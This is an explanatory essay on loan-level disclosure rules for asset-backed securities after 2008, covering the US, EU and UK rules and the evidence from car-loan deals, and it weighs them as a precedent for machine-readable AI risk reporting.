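# Loan-level disclosure after 2008 as a precedent for mandatory, machine-readable reporting on AI systems

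## What is being compared, and why did 2008 lead to loan-by-loan reporting?

Loan-level disclosure means reporting every loan behind a security as a separate record in a fixed format. Previously, investors received averages and totals. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States required loan-level disclosure for many publicly sold securities backed by mortgages, car loans and certain other debts. European authorities adopted similar requirements. Regulators reasoned that investors who could see the loans would judge the risk for themselves and rely less on credit ratings.

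Some researchers now want something similar for artificial intelligence. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI governance, proposes a "risk manifest", a file that lists an AI system's properties and limitations in standard fields so that software can parse, check and compare them. Whether mortgages are a good precedent depends on what went wrong with them.

### From a loan to a security

Until the early 1970s an American bank that made a mortgage usually kept it. Deposits funded the loan, and if the borrower stopped paying, the bank took the loss. Securitization separates making a loan from owning it, roughly like this:

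1. A lender makes loans and sells them, often at a small profit. A batch of mortgages with $100 million outstanding might fetch $102 million.
2. An issuer buys a few thousand of these loans and moves them into a trust, a separate legal entity that exists to hold them. The loans in the trust are the pool.
3. The trust pays for the pool by selling asset-backed securities (ABS), whose holders receive what the borrowers pay in. If the loans are home mortgages, the security is a residential mortgage-backed security (RMBS).
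4. Rating agencies, chiefly Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, grade the securities. Investors buy them, often through a fund manager.

The trust sells its securities in slices, or tranches, each with its own priority for payment. *Securitization and the Mortgage Crisis* (2010), a staff paper for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress appointed to investigate the crisis, works through a typical case. The top-graded tranche, AAA, makes up 92 percent of the deal, followed by an AA tranche of 3 percent, a BBB tranche of 4 percent and an ungraded residual tranche of 1 percent. If losses on the mortgages come to 4 percent of the total, the residual tranche absorbs the first 1 percent and becomes worthless. The other 3 percent falls on the BBB tranche, whose holders lose three quarters of their principal. The AA and AAA holders lose nothing.

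This is how a pool of risky mortgages could back bonds that were mostly rated AAA. It also means that the price of a tranche depends on an estimate of how many loans will go bad, and a modest error in that estimate can ruin an investor who is among the last to be paid.

### What each buyer did not know

Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008), in *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, identify seven points of friction in this chain. They attribute all seven to the fact that one party to a deal usually knows more about the loans than the other. They follow a real pool of loans through the process. In the second quarter of 2006, New Century Financial, the country's second-largest subprime lender, made 3,949 loans worth $881 million to borrowers with weak credit. Goldman Sachs bought the loans and put them into a trust.

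Only the lender had dealt with the borrower, and it was about to sell the loan. Some loan files were false, which was a separate problem. Lenders gave warranties on their loans and agreed to buy back any that breached them, but a lender could keep that promise only if it had enough capital. New Century, one of these lenders, filed for bankruptcy in April 2007.

An issuer can check the lender's work, but little restrains the lender if the issuer skips the check or ignores the results. The issuer in turn knows more about the loans than anyone later in the chain, so it can keep the good ones and securitize the bad ones.

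Rating agencies could often see more than investors could. *Asset-Level Transparency and the (E)valuation of Asset-Backed Securities* (Neilson, Ryan and colleagues, 2021) cites analysts at one of the big three agencies, who said that issuers of car-loan securities would hand over loan-by-loan data on request. But the agencies did limited checks on lenders and issuers, and the issuers paid their fees. The paper suggests that the agencies may have lacked the incentive to work through so much data when investors had no way to catch a bad rating.

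Investors came last and got mostly pool-level data. In the New Century deal, the average borrower had a FICO credit score of 626, where higher is better, and 31.4 percent of borrowers scored below 600. The average loan-to-value ratio, which is the debt secured on a home as a share of its appraised value, was 80.34 percent, and 9.3 percent of the loans had a ratio above 90 percent. The prospectus also described New Century's lending guidelines and warned investors to expect "a substantial portion of the mortgage loans" to be exceptions to them, as the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff noted. Investors could not tell from this warning which loans were exceptions.

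About 79 percent of the deal was rated AAA. By August 2007, 7.6 percent of the loans were in foreclosure, and Ashcraft and Schuermann used a method from the bank UBS to project lifetime losses of 8.58 percent of the pool, or twice that on harsher assumptions. If we ignore the extra interest that the trust collected as a cushion, even the lower figure is enough to wipe out every tranche rated BBB+ or lower and cause losses in those rated A.

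Some issuers of publicly sold RMBS supplied loan records before the crisis, though in no standard form, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2014) acknowledged in *Asset-Backed Securities Disclosure and Registration*. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, had never required them to. The same document cites Sheila Bair, who headed the federal deposit insurer during the crisis, as saying that ABS investors did not look at the quality of individual loans and lacked both detailed data and the time to analyze it. A standard format can fix records that are missing or impossible to compare, but it can't ensure that investors examine them.

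### Risk layering

An accurate average can still mislead. Suppose there are two hypothetical pools, each with 100 loans of equal size. In each pool, 20 borrowers have a low credit score of 580 and the rest have 700, while 20 loans have a high loan-to-value ratio of 95 percent and the rest have 75 percent. Both pools have an average score of 676 and an average ratio of 79 percent.

In pool A the low scores and the high ratios belong to different loans, while in pool B they belong to the same 20 loans. This example assumes default rates of 2 percent for loans with neither risk factor, 4 percent for loans with one, and 25 percent for loans with both.

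| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| No risk factor | 60 loans, 1.2 defaults | 80 loans, 1.6 defaults |
| One risk factor | 40 loans, 1.6 defaults | none |
| Both risk factors | none | 20 loans, 5.0 defaults |
| Expected defaults | 2.8 | 6.6 |

More than twice as many loans default in pool B as in pool A. If each default costs 37 percent of the loan, the figure in the UBS method, pool A loses 1.04 percent of its value and pool B loses 2.44 percent. In the 92-3-4-1 deal described above, the gap is wider for the BBB holders, who lose about 1 percent of their principal on pool A and 36 percent on pool B. An investor who had only the averages would have had no reason to pay less for B.

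This is called risk layering, which means that several warning signs occur on the same loan. Even detailed pool-level statistics can't show it, so a record for each loan is needed. Two pools could have identical distributions of credit scores and of loan-to-value ratios, yet differ in how often a low score and a high ratio occur on the same loan.

The default rates in the example are made up, but real pools show the same pattern. In the New Century pool, Ashcraft and Schuermann found that borrowers with high credit scores tended to have much larger loans and higher loan-to-value ratios, and were less likely to have fully documented their finances or to live in the house. The two economists suspected that many were speculators hoping to resell at a profit. Investors could not have inferred this from the pool's average score of 626. In car-loan securities, Neilson and colleagues measured layering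 as the share of loans with at least three of five high-risk traits. Before loan-level reporting began, pools with more layering went on to have more defaults, even after accounting for their averages, yet investors had not demanded a higher yield for holding them, perhaps because they could not see the layering. The rating agency KBRA's *Auto Loan ABS* reports that since 2022 late payments and losses have risen far more among financially stretched borrowers than among strong ones, and that pool averages can obscure how many stretched borrowers a deal contains.

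Seventeen issuers of car-loan securities objected to reporting at this level of detail, telling the SEC that "a single receivable is simply immaterial" in pools as large as theirs. These pools typically hold 20,000 to 100,000 loans or leases, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Transparency and the (E)valuation of Asset-Backed Securities*. The issuers were right about the single loan, but investors want the records for the pattern across them, so the immateriality of each loan is no argument against reporting them all. A better objection, which only evidence can settle, is that investors might not have the capacity to process so much data, or might not bother.

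### Why Congress and the SEC chose the loans

In March 2008, Ashcraft and Schuermann were not convinced that new regulation was needed. They thought the market was already correcting itself, and they wanted investors to judge fund managers against better benchmarks and to insist that lenders or issuers keep the riskiest tranche. The global crisis that followed made that position hard to defend. The SEC proposed loan-level reporting in April 2010. That July, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, and section 942(b) directed the SEC to require loan-level data wherever investors need it for their own due diligence. The crisis commission published its final report in 2011. According to Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*, the majority cited "lack of transparency" alongside excessive borrowing and risky investments, and called the rating agencies' failures essential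 to the collapse.

Until 2014, an issuer that wanted to use the SEC's fast track for public sales needed an investment-grade rating on the securities. The SEC removed that condition in Regulation AB II, the same package of rules that introduced loan-level reporting. Because it was telling investors to stop relying on ratings, it had to give them other information to use. The loan-level rules took effect in November 2016, with the required fields listed in Schedule AL. The European Central Bank and the Bank of England already asked for loan-level data on certain ABS that banks offered them as collateral. In September 2025 the SEC (2025) reopened its ABS rules to public comment.

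The case for loan-level data is that buyers could not price what they were buying. It does not depend on whether securitization caused the wave of defaults. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff said researchers disagreed about how far it did.

### The AI version of the argument

An AI model is a trained network, identified by its weights, the numbers that training produces. An AI system is what a user interacts with: one or more models together with instructions, tools, filters, memory and an interface. The developer trains or supplies the model, and the deployer puts a system built on it into use. Sometimes one company does both. If a hospital builds a triage assistant on a model it rents from an AI company, the hospital is the deployer. Even an accurate report on the rented model would not cover the instructions the hospital wrote or the patient records the assistant can open.

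AI documentation today looks much like the old mortgage prospectus. Most AI "nutrition labels", according to *Position*, are for people to read. They lack standard fields and explicit version numbers. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) examines the public lists that some governments keep of the algorithms they use. It favors a layered arrangement, in which general readers see a plain entry and technical readers can open structured documentation of the underlying model.

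The argument from mortgages says that loan-level reporting exposed a hidden risk to people who could do something about it, and that a similar duty would do the same for AI. It needs five premises:

1. The facts that matter fit into standard fields.
2. The reported facts are true.
3. Someone able to act on the reports reads them.
4. Firms cannot easily avoid the duty to report.
5. A report stays accurate after the firm files it.

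All five have to hold. A flawless template full of invented incomes is useless, and so is a truthful one that nobody opens.

The record in finance tests the first four. AI reporting may not produce the same results, and there is already reason for doubt about the readers. Someone who buys an ABS reads the loan data because their own money is at risk. Many people harmed by AI systems have no such stake in the company and no power over it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared reported AI incidents with 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies and other organizations that provide or deploy AI. The filings disclosed the types of risk involved in 67 percent of system failures, but in only 2 percent of harms to society. This gap is consistent with securities law, which bases disclosure on what a reasonable investor would consider important.

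AI differs most from mortgages on the last premise, that a report stays accurate. A mortgage can change when the borrower misses payments or the firm collecting them agrees to new terms, but it remains the same loan, and periodic reports can update the same fields throughout. A deployer can give an AI system a new model, new instructions or a new tool in an afternoon, and the test results on file may then describe a system that is no longer in use.

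## What did the rules make issuers report, and in what format?

Tracking a loan from month to month requires deciding in advance which facts to report, and the US Congress left most of those decisions to the SEC. Section 942(b) of the Dodd-Frank Act calls for loan-level data only where it is "necessary for investors to independently perform due diligence". According to the SEC's summary (2025), the section also calls for a standard format so that investors can compare securities in similar asset classes. The section lists a few items to include, such as identifying codes for loan brokers and lenders, but contains no template.

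The word "necessary" was vague enough to let the SEC decide which kinds of loan to cover and how much to ask about each. Its first proposal, in April 2010, came out before Dodd-Frank passed and applied to most asset classes. In July 2011 it revised the parts that overlapped with the Act and asked the public how best to carry out section 942(b). In February 2014 it reopened the comment period, mainly to ask how to release the data without exposing borrowers. The three rounds brought in 240 letters. The commissioners adopted the rules that August and gave issuers until November 23, 2016 to start reporting loan by loan, more than six and a half years after the first proposal.

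### The fields

Schedule AL has a separate template for each asset class it covers.

| Asset class | Fields for each asset |
|---|---|
| Residential mortgages | 270 |
| Commercial mortgages | 152 |
| Auto loans | 72 |
| Auto leases | 66 |
| Debt securities | 60 |

The debt-security template also applies when an issuer repackages existing ABS into new ones.

According to the SEC, 165 of the mortgage template's 270 fields apply only in stated circumstances, which leaves 105 that apply to every mortgage. If a loan has a fixed rate, for example, the issuer skips the fields about rate adjustments. The template is long because it has to cover every kind of mortgage that a lender might put into a pool and anything that might happen to the loan later.

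The SEC groups most of the fields under the payments a borrower owes, the property or vehicle that secures the debt, the borrower's payment record, and what the servicer (the firm that collects the payments) has done about missed payments. Other fields record how far the lender verified the borrower's income and job. The SEC cut back some fields or made them less precise to make it harder to identify borrowers.

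For mortgages, the SEC drew this vocabulary from data standards set by an industry body called MISMO, from what lenders already reported to the government-backed buyers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and from a disclosure package that a securitization trade association had published in 2009. So the mortgage industry had spent years agreeing on what a "loan-to-value ratio" was before any regulator made the field compulsory. The SEC chose among these existing definitions and made one set binding on every public seller.

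In an old prospectus, "full documentation" could mean whatever the lender's guidelines meant by it. Schedule AL replaces such phrases with numbered answers that have set definitions. For the borrower's income on an auto loan, code 1 means that the borrower didn't state an income, code 2 means that the borrower stated one but the lender didn't verify it, and higher codes mean increasingly thorough checks. Software can then put answers from different lenders in the same column.

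### One car loan, from prospectus to monthly update

In an invented example, a borrower with a credit score of 641 takes out a $20,000 loan at 9 percent over 60 months to buy a used car in March 2025. The monthly payment is $415. The borrower makes the first six payments on time, and in October the lender includes the loan in a pool of 60,000 that it plans to sell to the public.

The issuer turns each loan into a record in XML, a text format in which a named tag encloses every value. This is part of the record for our loan, slightly simplified:

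```xml
<assets>
  <assetNumber>4127</assetNumber>
  <reportingPeriodEndingDate>09-30-2025</reportingPeriodEndingDate>
  <originalLoanAmount>20000.00</originalLoanAmount>
  <vehicleNewUsedCode>2</vehicleNewUsedCode>
  <obligorCreditScore>641</obligorCreditScore>
  <obligorIncomeVerificationLevelCode>2</obligorIncomeVerificationLevelCode>
  <reportingPeriodActualEndBalanceAmount>18378.85</reportingPeriodActualEndBalanceAmount>
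  <currentDelinquencyStatus>0</currentDelinquencyStatus>
</assets>
```

The "obligor" is the borrower. Code 2 means "used" in the vehicle field and "stated but not verified" in the income field. With up to 72 fields for each of 60,000 loans, the file can hold 4.3 million values. That is too many for a person to read, so the format matters as much as the content. An analyst can write a few lines of code to count the loans that combine a credit score below 650, an unverified income and a used car, and then run the same code on another issuer's pool. A PDF with the same facts would be nearly useless for this.

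The issuer attaches the file to Form ABS-EE, the form for these data files, and submits it to EDGAR, the SEC's free public database. The data legally becomes part of the prospectus. An issuer using the SEC's fast track for public offerings must also file a preliminary prospectus at least three business days before the first sale. If anything material other than the price then changes, the issuer must file a supplement at least 48 hours before the first sale to explain the change.

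The SEC introduced the three-day waiting period after investors complained that in a heated market they could not refuse to buy until they had studied a deal, because someone else would take their place. The SEC's original proposal was stricter, since a material change would have required a new preliminary prospectus and restarted the waiting period. Three days is enough to run existing software on a new file, but it would be tight for an investor who had to build the software first.

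The fast track has other conditions, which replaced the old requirement of an investment-grade rating. The conditions listed by the SEC (2014) include a certification about the prospectus and the deal's structure from the chief executive of the depositor, the company that puts the loans into the trust. The contracts must also provide for a way to resolve disputes and for a review of the loans against the seller's warranties after certain trigger events. The review is required because a data file alone gives investors no remedy when a loan doesn't match its description.

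Reporting continues after the sale. Each time the trust pays its investors, usually once a month for car loans, the issuer has 15 days to file Form 10-D, which reports the money collected and who received it. The issuer files it with a new Form ABS-EE, which contains an updated record of every loan. Suppose our borrower pays through March 2026, then misses the payments due in April and May. In June the servicer moves the two missed payments to the end of the loan, and the borrower makes a normal payment of $415.

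| Field | Sept. 30, 2025 | May 31, 2026 | June 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan number | 4127 | 4127 | 4127 |
| Original amount | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Original interest rate | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Credit score when the loan was made | 641 | 641 | 641 |
| Current balance | $18,379 | $16,683 | $16,644 |
| Days past due | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Months remaining | 54 | 46 | 47 |
| Modified in this period | No | No | Yes |

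The first four rows never change. The loan number lets software link this month's record to last month's. The other three describe the loan when it was made, so they can become outdated. The credit score stays at 641 even if the borrower has since lost a job and fallen behind on other bills.

The bottom four rows show why investors need more than one month's record. In June the loan is current again, with zero days past due, just like a loan whose borrower never missed a payment. But only about $40 of the June payment went toward the balance, because three months of interest had built up. A servicer that grants many such extensions can lower a pool's reported delinquency rate while the borrowers are no better off. An investor can see what happened by reading the modification field together with the May record.

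The template has fields for the whole life of the loan, including the ways it can go wrong. If the borrower stops paying for good, the issuer fills in fields that were previously irrelevant, such as the amount written off, the proceeds from repossessing the car and any later recoveries.

### What the SEC proposed and did not adopt

The 2010 proposal had specific requirements for student loans, equipment loans and leases, credit card balances, and floorplan loans, which finance the cars on a dealer's lot. The final rules left all of these out of Schedule AL. In 2014 the SEC said it was still considering the best approach for the remaining asset classes, and by 2025 it had added none.

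A credit card pool can contain millions of accounts whose balances go up and down, so even the 2010 proposal would have let issuers group accounts into standard bands for traits such as credit score and days past due. Grouping can preserve the information investors need. For example, a table that counts the accounts with both a low score and a late payment still shows risk layering. But whoever designs the table has to guess in advance which combinations will matter.

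The second omission let issuers avoid the rules by selling privately. A Rule 144A offering is a sale to large institutional investors that needs no SEC registration. The SEC had proposed that sellers using this and certain other exemptions for ABS give buyers a contractual right to request the kind of information that public buyers received. Without that condition, Schedule AL applies only to issuers that choose to sell publicly. Car lenders mostly chose to do so. No private issuer has made a registered sale of securities backed by home mortgages since June 2013, so the home mortgage template, the longest of the five, has had no such deals to cover.

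The SEC also dropped, at least for the time being, the part of the 2010 proposal that would have made issuers file a deal's payment rules as a working computer program in Python. Investors can use loan data to estimate how much money is likely to come in, but the value of a tranche also depends on the payment rules, which determine who gets the money and in what order. In the simple four-tranche deal described earlier, those rules fit in a sentence. In a real deal they can take up many pages of a contract, with triggers that redirect cash when losses pass some threshold. With the program, an investor could have entered assumptions about defaults and seen the effect on each tranche.

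That would have closed a gap. The loan data is machine-readable, but the contract that divides up the loans' proceeds is mostly prose, so an investor has to translate it into a model or pay a vendor that has already done so. Even a small fund with good programmers, which can download the data on every loan in a deal for free, can't price a tranche until it has done one or the other.

### Europe started with collateral

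European loan-level reporting began with the European Central Bank's (ECB) lending terms. Commercial banks borrow from the ECB and the euro area's national central banks by pledging assets as collateral. After 2008, European banks kept much of what they securitized and pledged it as collateral instead of selling it. The central banks could therefore be left with many of these securities if a borrowing bank failed, and they had as much trouble as any other investor finding out what loans backed them.

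From January 2013, a bank that wanted to pledge an ABS had to make sure that loan-level data on it was available in the ECB's template and updated at least quarterly. The ECB began with home mortgages and small-business loans, then added commercial mortgages, car loans, leases, consumer loans and credit cards over the next year or so. The data went to the European DataWarehouse, a company set up in Frankfurt to collect and check the files and give users access to them.

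The templates had to cope with old loans. A bank that made a mortgage in 1998 might never have recorded the borrower's employment status, and no regulation could make it do so retroactively. So the ECB let banks enter a "no data" code in place of a missing value, and the EU later adopted a similar set:

- ND1: the lender did not collect the fact, because its lending criteria did not require it.
- ND2: the lender collected it when making the loan but did not load it into the reporting system.
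- ND3: the lender collected it but keeps it in a separate system.
- ND4, followed by a date: the lender has it and will be able to report it from that date.
- ND5: the field does not apply to this loan.

A blank cell could mean any of these, and the differences matter. ND5 is harmless. ND1 in an income field is a warning about how the bank lends, while ND3 is only a sign of bad computer systems. Firms may also be tempted to enter ND2 because it is less work than searching an archive. For that reason the EU rules forbid firms to use the codes to get around the requirements, and regulators limit how many a file may contain. In its 2025 request for comment, the SEC raised a related idea for American mortgages, under which issuers would provide a value or explain why it is missing.

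### The EU's general duty

The EU's Securitisation Regulation, passed in December 2017 and in effect since 2019, made loan-level reporting a legal duty whether or not a bank offers the security to the central bank as collateral. The lender, the firm that arranges the deal and the entity that holds the loans must choose one of the three to report on every loan in the pool, normally every quarter. The European Securities and Markets Authority drafted templates for mortgages, corporate loans, car loans, credit cards and other classes, and these became law in 2020. The central banks later adopted them in place of the ECB's own templates.

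Unlike American law, EU law requires both public deals, which need a prospectus, and private ones to use the templates. In a public deal, the data must also go to a securitization repository, a supervised company that stores the files and makes them available to investors and authorities. The European DataWarehouse became one. In a private deal, the same data can go directly to investors.

EU law also requires institutional investors, such as pension funds and insurers, to check before buying that the seller has met the disclosure rules. An institution that buys a deal with no data therefore breaks the law itself. In the United States, an investor can ignore the Schedule AL file without breaking any securities rule.

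### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

The EU and the UK, which kept the EU rules after Brexit and then rewrote them, have both decided that these duties cost too much. The European Commission proposed a reform package on June 17, 2025, according to European DataWarehouse's *EU Securitisation Reform*. A European Parliament summary says the package was partly meant to simplify the templates and cut the number of required fields. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on October 21, 2026. EUbusiness' *EU Council and Parliament strike deal to revitalise EU securitisation market* (2026) reports that both institutions still have to approve it formally, so the existing templates remain in force for now.

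Hintze (2026), in *EU Securitization Reform Gains Momentum*, cites lawyers at Paul Hastings who expect the deal to remove at least 35 percent of the mandatory fields. They also expect more use of aggregated reporting for pools of very many small debts, such as credit card balances. The changes could take effect by mid-2027. A structured-finance analyst at the rating agency Scope told Hintze that it is uncertain how much they will simplify issuers' work. That seems right, since a lender that has already built a system to export a field saves little by switching it off. The effect on investors depends on which fields are removed, which the 35 percent figure doesn't show.

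The case for aggregated reporting has the same weakness as a similar objection from American car-loan issuers, who argued that a single loan in a large pool is immaterial. A committee position summarized by the European Parliament would have had the European Banking Authority decide which asset classes are granular enough for aggregated reporting, and it listed mortgages and car loans among the classes to consider. Aggregation would do little harm to credit card data if the tables break it down by the right combinations of traits, but for mortgages it could bring back the averages that hid problems before 2008.

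The UK has gone further on one point, mandatory reporting to repositories. On November 25, 2026, its two regulators published revised rules. Those of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, are final, and those of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises markets, are nearly final. Financial News' *PRA and FCA ease securitisation rules, keep 5% retention* (2026) reports that the PRA has dropped the reporting requirement because it judged that the benefits of collecting the data centrally no longer justify the costs. Eight respondents supported the change. One objected that repositories let investors and regulators compare deals, and another pointed out that they could help catch fraud and double pledging, in which a firm uses the same loan to back two deals.

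The point about double pledging deserves more weight than the number of letters that mention it would suggest. Only someone who has the files for two deals can see that the same loan appears in both. British issuers must still provide information to their investors, but comparing deals is much harder when each file goes only to the investors in that deal.

In February 2026 the FCA also proposed reducing the number of templates, simplifying the rest and ending the distinction between public and private deals, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA consults on reforming the UK securitisation requirements* (2026) describes. A new template for securitized corporate loans would have 43 percent fewer fields than the existing corporate one, according to *FCA consultation on securitisation review* by AIMA, a trade body for investment managers. The consultation itself, the FCA's *CP26/6* (2026), also proposed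 bringing the templates closer to those that the Bank of England requires for collateral. This is the most sensible part of the package, because a bank could then prepare one file for both purposes. The savings from the PRA's side of the transparency changes looked modest, at about £2.2 million across the market by the regulator's estimate, which Regulation Tomorrow reports in *PRA consults on significant reforms to UK securitisation requirements* (2026).

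### Three ways to make a firm report

American and European regulators asked for broadly similar data, but they had different holds over the firms that had to supply it.

| | Condition of public sale | Condition of central-bank credit | General legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Schedule AL | ECB collateral rules | EU Securitisation Regulation |
| Who must report | Issuers in registered offerings of covered assets | Banks that pledge ABS | Parties to public and private deals |
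| Consequence of refusing | No registered sale | No loan against that security | Breach of the law |
| Main way out | Sell under Rule 144A | Pledge something else | Do not securitize |

Because disclosure is a condition of public sale, an issuer that dislikes the template can sell privately instead if private buyers will pay nearly as much. The regulator then learns less than it would have under a shorter template. The SEC can discourage this by making the public market more attractive or the private market more demanding. In 2010 it proposed making the private market more demanding, but it didn't follow through.

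The ECB could require disclosure more easily because it could refuse to lend against a security with missing data, which took no new statute and no proof of wrongdoing. Banks needed the money, and in 2013 many of them had few better options. But this approach works only on firms that want central-bank credit, and it is weaker when they have plenty of government bonds to pledge instead.

A general duty is harder for issuers to avoid. It also covers deals for which the template makes little sense, such as a private sale to a single investor who has already negotiated for better data, and each of these deals gives the industry another argument for cutting the rules back. The duty on buyers extends the rules' reach to sellers outside the EU. In a draft text, the Council of the EU (2025) criticized the current requirement that foreign issuers use the EU's templates if they want European institutions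 to buy. An American car lender that has filed every field of Schedule AL on EDGAR must therefore fill in a second template before a Dutch pension fund may buy its bonds.

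## Did investors use the data and price risk better?

Car loans are the only good American test of whether loan-level data helped investors. Issuers had all but stopped registering home-mortgage deals by the time the rule took effect. Issuers of commercial-mortgage securities already described each loan in an annex to the prospectus, so the rule changed little for them. Car lenders had published only averages and summary tables, but from November 23, 2016 they had to publish data on every loan.

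Neilson and colleagues used this abrupt change to test whether investors got better at telling safe deals from risky ones. They probably did, although something else may explain part of the improvement. But other researchers found that disclosure made some low-risk securities harder to trade or borrow against.

### How the comparison works

Neilson and colleagues used difference-in-differences to separate the effect of the rule from other changes after 2016. They measured the change among car-loan deals and subtracted the change over the same period among deals that the rule didn't cover. This removes anything that affects both groups equally. The difference that remains is the effect of the rule, provided that the two groups would have moved in parallel without it.

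The sample started with 1,922 deals sold between June 2013 and November 2018. Removing 1,297 private sales and 39 deals with no data on losses left 586 registered deals from 35 firms. Car loans and leases backed 317 of them. The other 269, used as controls, were 215 credit-card deals, 37 equipment deals and 17 student-loan deals.

For each deal, they recorded the initial yield spread, which is the extra interest the securities paid over US Treasury debt of similar maturity. Investors demand a larger spread when they think a deal is riskier. They measured the outcome by the default rate, which is the share of the pool's original balance that the lender had written off six months after the sale. The average spread was 0.53 percentage points and the average default rate was 0.27 percent.

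If investors are half guessing about what is in a pool, a large spread is only a weak warning of defaults. Better information should make it a stronger one. In simplified form, the regression was:

default rate = *b* × (spread × car deal × after the rule) + other terms

"Car deal" and "after the rule" each equal 1 or 0, so *b* measures how much more the link between spreads and defaults steepened for car deals than for the controls. The other terms account for factors such as the number of tranches, the issuer, and the average default rate for each type of asset in each quarter.

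### Spreads and ratings became better predictors

The estimate of *b* was 1.08. For two car-loan deals whose initial spreads differed by one standard deviation (0.21 points), the expected gap between their default rates was 0.23 points wider after the rule than before, relative to the controls. That is a large change when the average default rate is 0.27 percent. It means that a large spread had become a more reliable sign of defaults, not that disclosure caused them.

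Credit ratings became better predictors of default too. After the rule, a rating one standard deviation (0.57 of a notch) worse was associated with an extra 0.12 points of defaults, again relative to the controls. After removing the variation in defaults due to the other terms, Neilson and colleagues also calculated how much the spreads and ratings could explain.

| Variation in defaults explained | Car deals, before | Car deals, after | Controls, before | Controls, after |
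|---|---|---|---|---|
| By initial spread | 2% | 19% | 1% | 3% |
| By initial rating | 3% | 19% | 1% | 1% |

The improvement came almost entirely from deals with a lot of risk layering, in which the same loans combine several warning signs. In deals with little layering, the estimate of *b* was practically zero. Before the rule, heavily layered deals with larger spreads went on to have fewer defaults than the other terms would predict, while after it they had more. This comparison involves some guesswork, since no loan records exist for the earlier deals. Neilson and colleagues assumed that an issuer whose later deals were heavily layered had sold similar ones before.

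The predictive power of spreads also improved more in deals with many tranches, where a small error in assessing the pool can do more damage to any one security. For ratings, the difference between simple and complex deals was not statistically significant.

After the rule, the yields investors accepted fell by about 0.09 percentage points relative to the controls. Neither ratings nor defaults changed enough to account for this, so Neilson and colleagues concluded that investors were charging less for uncertainty. The estimate barely meets the loosest conventional standard of statistical significance and is the weakest of their main results.

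### Defaults rose at the same time

Between the two periods, the average default rate for car deals rose from 0.25 to 0.43 percent, an increase of 72 percent. For the controls it rose from 0.21 to 0.26 percent, or 24 percent. Neilson and colleagues have no specific explanation for the difference. Car lenders do not seem to have loosened their standards, since credit scores and loan sizes stayed about the same and loan-to-value ratios fell.

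This matters because a rise in defaults can make spreads look more informative even if investors have learned nothing. Suppose one deal has a spread of 0.4 points and a default rate of 0.2 percent, while another has a spread of 0.6 points and a default rate of 0.3 percent. If defaults double while spreads stay the same, the default rates become 0.4 and 0.6 percent. The gap between them also doubles, so the measured link between spreads and defaults is twice as steep.

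Neilson and colleagues have several answers, including that the extra rise in car-loan defaults stops being statistically significant once they account for the features of the deals, the issuers and the timing. The figures in the table are also partly protected, because a uniform doubling of defaults would not change the share of variation explained. But a shock that mainly hit weak borrowers could increase that share, mostly in the heavily layered deals, where disclosure should also have most of its effect.

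A test that doesn't use defaults gives a better answer. If investors price a security well at the start, later news should change its price less. Neilson and colleagues compared initial spreads with the spreads implied by actual trades about six months later. After the rule, the gap between them narrowed for car deals relative to the controls. The timing also supports disclosure as the explanation. The link between spreads and defaults became sharply stronger among car deals after November 2016, while it stayed nearly flat among the controls. When the researchers pretended that the rule had begun two years earlier, they found no improvement.

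Another cause is possible, but disclosure is the more likely explanation, because any other cause would have to have arrived at about the same time as the rule, affected car loans more than other debts, and brought later prices closer to initial ones. The size of the effect is less certain, particularly because six months is a short part of a five-year car loan. The results held at four and eight months, but even eight months leaves out most of the period in which borrowers can default.

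### Better ratings from the same data

The improvement in ratings is puzzling, because rating agencies could already get the loan records on request. None of the big three substantially changed its methods after the rule. Only Fitch updated its criteria for car-loan securities, and it described the new version as "substantially unchanged".

Neilson and colleagues attribute the improvement to market discipline. Once the records were public, investors could use them to estimate losses and notice when a tranche rated AA looked more like an A. A rating agency that expected these checks would have a reason to rate tranches properly.

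This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because nobody observed the agencies working harder. Ratings would also have improved, without any extra effort, if defaults among car borrowers had become easier to predict. The ratings result therefore adds less support for disclosure than it first appears to, because the agencies were the one group whose information did not change, and they improved about as much as investors did.

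The SEC had hoped that loan-level data would make investors less dependent on the rating agencies, but according to a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary (2018) of an earlier draft, the data did not reduce their reliance on ratings. If the market-discipline account is right, small investors who never open a loan file can still benefit, because other investors' scrutiny makes the ratings more accurate.

### How many investors opened the files

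The SEC used to publish logs of downloads from EDGAR, including the internet address behind each one. These logs cover the new rule's first seven months, when issuers sold 24 car-loan deals. Neilson and colleagues counted downloads from the filing of the preliminary prospectus to the day before the final one was filed. This period, when investors decide what yield they want, averaged eight days.

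On average, 149 addresses downloaded a deal's preliminary prospectus, 126 downloaded its loan-level data, and 78 downloaded both. If each investor used a single address, 78 of 149 prospective investors, or 52 percent, got the data. But some investors may have downloaded the prospectus on one computer and the data on another. If that is true of all 48 addresses that downloaded only the data, the share rises to 126 of 149, or 85 percent. More than 85 percent of the downloads came in the first three days.

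These figures are good evidence of interest, but the range of 52 to 85 percent is less reliable than it looks. It treats everyone who downloaded a prospectus as a prospective investor. Car lenders had warned the SEC that competitors would use the files to reverse-engineer their credit-scoring models, so some of the 126 addresses may have belonged to rival lenders. But a data vendor can download a file once and supply it to dozens of clients, in which case most of the readers don't appear in the logs. Some people may also have downloaded the files out of curiosity about a new kind of filing, without analyzing the millions of values in them.

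Some firms did analyze the data. *Auto ABS Loan-Level Data* (Yang, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) reports that adding the loan-level fields to a model at MSCI, a company that sells such tools to investors, improved risk analysis. A pension fund that buys such a model can use the records without employing anyone who can read them.

### What lenders still knew

Even with complete loan files, lenders know more about their loans than investors do. *Post-crisis Signals in Securitization* (Klee and Shin, 2020), a Federal Reserve Board study of the same kind of filings, found that car lenders still had private information about their loans and that they conveyed some of it indirectly through how long they kept a loan before securitizing it.

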